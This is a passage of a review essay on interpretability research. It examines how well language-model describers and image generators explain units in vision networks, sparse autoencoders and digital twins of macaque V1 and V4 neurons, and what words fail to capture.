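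The vanilla autoencoders were barely sparse, with half of their features active at once, so they are a poor test of the remedy. The matching pursuit autoencoders were by far the sparsest and had the best description scores. Yet the TopK autoencoders did worse than the vanilla ones despite being sparser, so sparsity alone doesn't make features easier to describe. The types rank differently on the monosemanticity score, with matching pursuit last. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is sufficient. I would trust the description score more here, because Klotz and colleagues found that the monosemanticity score hardly changes when the autoencoder is untrained.

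A small survey suggests that the captions kept the necessary information, at least for easy features. Sixteen people looked at pictures for two features, which the language model had labelled "branches" and "water", and predicted the activations. Their predictions correlated with the real values at 0.51 and 0.63 on average, while the language model's predictions, made from captions alone, correlated at 0.66 and 0.88. Captions could lose much more information about features without familiar names. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may come from poor captions rather than an uninterpretable feature.

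Their main comparison also leaves out the networks' own neurons, so it can't show whether autoencoders improve on them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compared autoencoder features with single neurons, using a measure that involves no text. The autoencoder's features were more interpretable than the neurons, but less interpretable than directions found by k-means, a much older method that groups similar activations.

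### What describers overlook

In 2024, Tong and colleagues reported pairs of images that people easily tell apart but to which CLIP gives nearly the same vector. Every phrase therefore gets nearly the same score for both images, however long the list of phrases. A captioning model that receives its images through CLIP's encoder has the same limitation. If a unit responds to only one image of such a pair, neither method can explain why.

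Describers have improved since then, but researchers still work around their weaknesses. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro to describe neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. They cite evidence, including work by Tong and colleagues, that such models tend to be more sensitive to objects and scenes than to exact shapes, and add that the models are poor at comparing many pictures at once. They therefore had Gemini caption each picture separately and then look for similarities in the captions. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026), one model likewise wrote captions and another summarised them, because existing vision-language models often described autoencoder features poorly when they worked directly from the pictures.

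Captions make comparison easier, but later steps can't use anything the captions leave out. If a unit responds to the spacing of a fence's bars and every caption reads only "fence", the summary can't include the spacing. Lad and colleagues asked for captions detailed enough to redraw the picture from, then had an image generator redraw it. The new pictures resembled the originals much more than they resembled random pictures, but fine details varied.

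Image generators can also make a good description look bad. When LINE searched for a description of the "weightlifting" unit, the language model proposed "weighted axis" because barbells and dumbbells both have a central bar with weights attached. Pictures generated from this phrase activated the unit far less than pictures of barbells or dumbbells did, but this gap reflects how the generator drew the phrase more than what the unit responds to. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that a user can spot such failures by looking at the pictures.

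LINE's label "graduation attire" has a different cause. LINE gave it to a feature that a classifier associates with bathing caps although it isn't part of the cap. Pictures of graduation attire activated the unit less than pictures from DiffExplainer, a method that uses the network's gradients to find strongly activating images. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this both to the unit, which they consider hard to describe, and to LINE's starting list of ImageNet class names, which were unrelated to the feature. A better list might have led LINE to a better label, so this case doesn't show that words are inadequate.

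### Patterns without a name

Some patterns that help a network are invisible to people. In a 2019 experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier assign each one to a different class. They then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs, using labels from the first classifier that would nearly all look wrong to a person. The new classifier still identified ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance. It must have learned patterns that are too faint for people to see but that predict the class in real photographs.

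A captioner trained on what people write would be unlikely to mention such a pattern. A researcher could still print the pattern, measure it or say which class it predicts, but none of this would tell a reader what to look for in a photograph. Nobody knows how many units in ordinary networks depend mainly on such patterns. DiffExplainer's pictures often activate units more than LINE's do, but Zaigrajew and colleagues say this is often due to visual noise that nobody can interpret. This suggests that part of what drives these units has no verbal description, although such noise may rarely occur in real photographs.

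Other patterns are visible but have no precise everyday name. Neuroscientists describe many neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, with a Gabor function, which represents a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges:

$$G(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2s^2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi(x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta)}{\lambda}+\phi\Big)$$

The size, angle, spacing and position of the stripes specify the pattern exactly. "Fine diagonal stripes" gives only a rough idea of the angle and spacing, so many different neurons could share that label. Words for textures have the same problem, since "woven" or "speckled" can describe many surfaces that a network may distinguish.

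But words can still describe a pattern that has no name. Lad and colleagues asked Gemini to prefer phrases such as "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" to "an eye". From the longer phrase, a reader can infer which shapes other than eyes might activate the neuron, which they could not do from a label chosen from a list of nouns.

### Measuring interpretability without text

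If a description predicts a unit poorly, the text alone can't show whether the problem lies in the describer or the unit. Tests without text can help. In one, people see pictures that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then decide which of two new pictures belongs with the strongly activating ones. They can succeed without being able to say what those pictures have in common. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports that researchers have extended this kind of analysis to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models.

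Far too few people are available to judge so many units. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) replaces them with models such as DreamSim and LPIPS, which imitate human judgements of how similar two pictures look. Its first test, an odd-one-out task, measures whether a unit's exemplars look alike. A second version measures how much the units in a set differ from one another, to estimate how many distinct concepts they cover. Neither test requires a description. Issa and colleagues presented the method at a vision science conference in May 2026, and their abstract gives no results.

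Combining such a test with a description score could help researchers find out why a description fails. If a unit's exemplars clearly look alike but its description predicts poorly, a better describer might find what they share. If the exemplars don't look alike, the unit may be polysemantic, or it may respond to something people can't see. The test can't separate these two cases, because models that imitate human perception share its limits. It may also miss abstract concepts whose examples look different from one another, such as toys. And since it uses only exemplars, it can't show how the unit responds to ordinary pictures.

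### Describing neurons in the visual cortex

The strongest evidence that language can describe visual units comes from Lad and colleagues' study of macaque monkeys. They examined 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, an area further along the visual pathway whose neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. They ran their tests on digital twins, computer models that predict each neuron's response to a picture. The models learned from recordings made while monkeys looked at photographs.

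The digital twins predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. Gemini captioned the 15 pictures with the highest predicted response and summarised what they had in common. Some neurons are normally active enough for a picture to suppress them, and for these Gemini also captioned and summarised the 15 pictures with the lowest predicted response. Another Google model, Imagen 4.0, generated new pictures from these descriptions. The team then moved, rotated and resized each new picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. For comparison, they put random pictures through the same search.

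The results show the share of neurons for which the best picture reached a given percentile of the neuron's responses to ImageNet pictures:

| Area | Aim | Threshold | Pictures from descriptions | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Activate | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Activate | Above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | Suppress | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
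| V4 | Suppress | Below 1st percentile | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 | Activate | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Activate | Above 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | Suppress | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1 | Suppress | Below 1st percentile | 47.8% | 4.0% |

These results are directly relevant to artificial networks because the digital twin for V4 models each neuron as a weighted combination of activations from a middle layer of ResNet-50. The descriptions therefore apply to learned directions in a vision network, which researchers have often found hard to label in middle layers.

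However, this ResNet-50 was adversarially trained, meaning it was trained to ignore tiny changes designed to mislead it. That should make it rely less on patterns people can't see, so the study largely avoids the hardest cases. The study also included only neurons whose responses the digital twins predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The excluded neurons could also be the hardest to describe.

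The 95th percentile is also a fairly lenient threshold. Out of 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, 60,000 activate a neuron at least that strongly, while the description came from the top 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures may not match the original 15. The test counts only the best picture after the search, so most pictures that fit a description could activate the neuron much less.

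Driving a neuron to an extreme also doesn't show that the description predicts its whole range of responses. A description that is too narrow can still pass, as it can in CoSy and other tests that rely on generated pictures. One neuron responds to eye-like shapes on any colour of background, but the generated pictures showed only some of those backgrounds and still activated it strongly. The team could test the whole range by checking how well each description predicts the responses to thousands of ordinary pictures. This would need no new recordings, because the digital twins can predict the response to any picture.

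Another problem is that every stage depends on ImageNet or on models that probably handle similar pictures well. Gemini can caption such pictures, Imagen can draw them and the digital twins can process them, so the stages' results may agree more than they would on unfamiliar material. Random ImageNet pictures had the same advantage but did much worse, so the descriptions must contain information about the neurons. It is unknown whether the descriptions would work as well for medical scans or drawings. Lad and colleagues consider tests on live animals an essential next step.

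According to Lad and colleagues, the descriptions usually captured the content that activates a neuron but often didn't specify that content's position, size or angle. The search supplied these details afterwards.

For V1, descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked much less well than descriptions of what activates it. There may be many unrelated ways to suppress a V1 neuron, and one description would then cover only a few of them. Lad and colleagues also suggest that language may be too coarse to specify exact angles and spacing, or that current models may not describe or draw them accurately. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

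A further analysis compared neurons in pairs. If language preserves what distinguishes neurons, two neurons with similar responses should also have similar descriptions. The team measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in several ways and calculated how well the results agreed with similarity in neural activity:

| How the team compared the neurons | Agreement with neural activity, V4 | Agreement with neural activity, V1 |
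|---|---|---|
| Image vectors of the exemplars | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Detailed captions of the exemplars | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Short descriptions | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Image vectors of pictures generated from the descriptions | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Pictures preserve more than text in both areas. But in V1 the largest loss occurs between the detailed captions and the short descriptions, which are both text, so words can express some of what the short descriptions leave out. Generating pictures from the descriptions restores part of the agreement, probably because the generator adds visual details that usually go with the words. A person who reads "a glossy, dark spherical form" may imagine similar details, but a text score doesn't count them.

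### What better describers could fix

Better describers should help most when a pattern is visible but current models miss it or draw it badly. Lad and colleagues noticed that newer models wrote better spatial descriptions than earlier ones, but did not measure the improvement. A model that could compare 15 pictures directly would no longer depend on what each caption mentioned. It could also give angles and sizes in numbers, which would make descriptions of simple patterns longer but more exact.

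Replacing one component may not be enough. In one of Chiaburu and colleagues' experiments, the average description score rose from 0.20 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.33 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Models with 12 and 26 billion parameters read the same captions but scored little or no higher, at 0.35 and 0.33. Similarly, when Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a newer image generator, FLUX.1, the average correlation barely changed, from 0.047 to 0.046. The captions, the search or the units themselves may be the bottleneck.

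A better describer can list more of the things a polysemantic unit responds to, provided that it is shown images of each. A description such as "trains or invertebrates" could be useful to a reader, but a list of 30 unrelated things would help little, and researchers would then need better units. The comparison with human labels suggests that better units sometimes exist, since simple classifiers found directions for bird attributes that the autoencoders had not isolated. FailSAE's features are another reason for caution, because most of those its developers inspected had no class-related concept in common.

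No description can teach a reader to recognise a pattern that people can't see. A describer could still report that a unit responds to a faint pattern the classifier associates with cats, and an experiment could confirm this. A user might then decide to retrain the classifier to ignore the pattern, but still couldn't predict from looking at a photograph whether the unit will respond.
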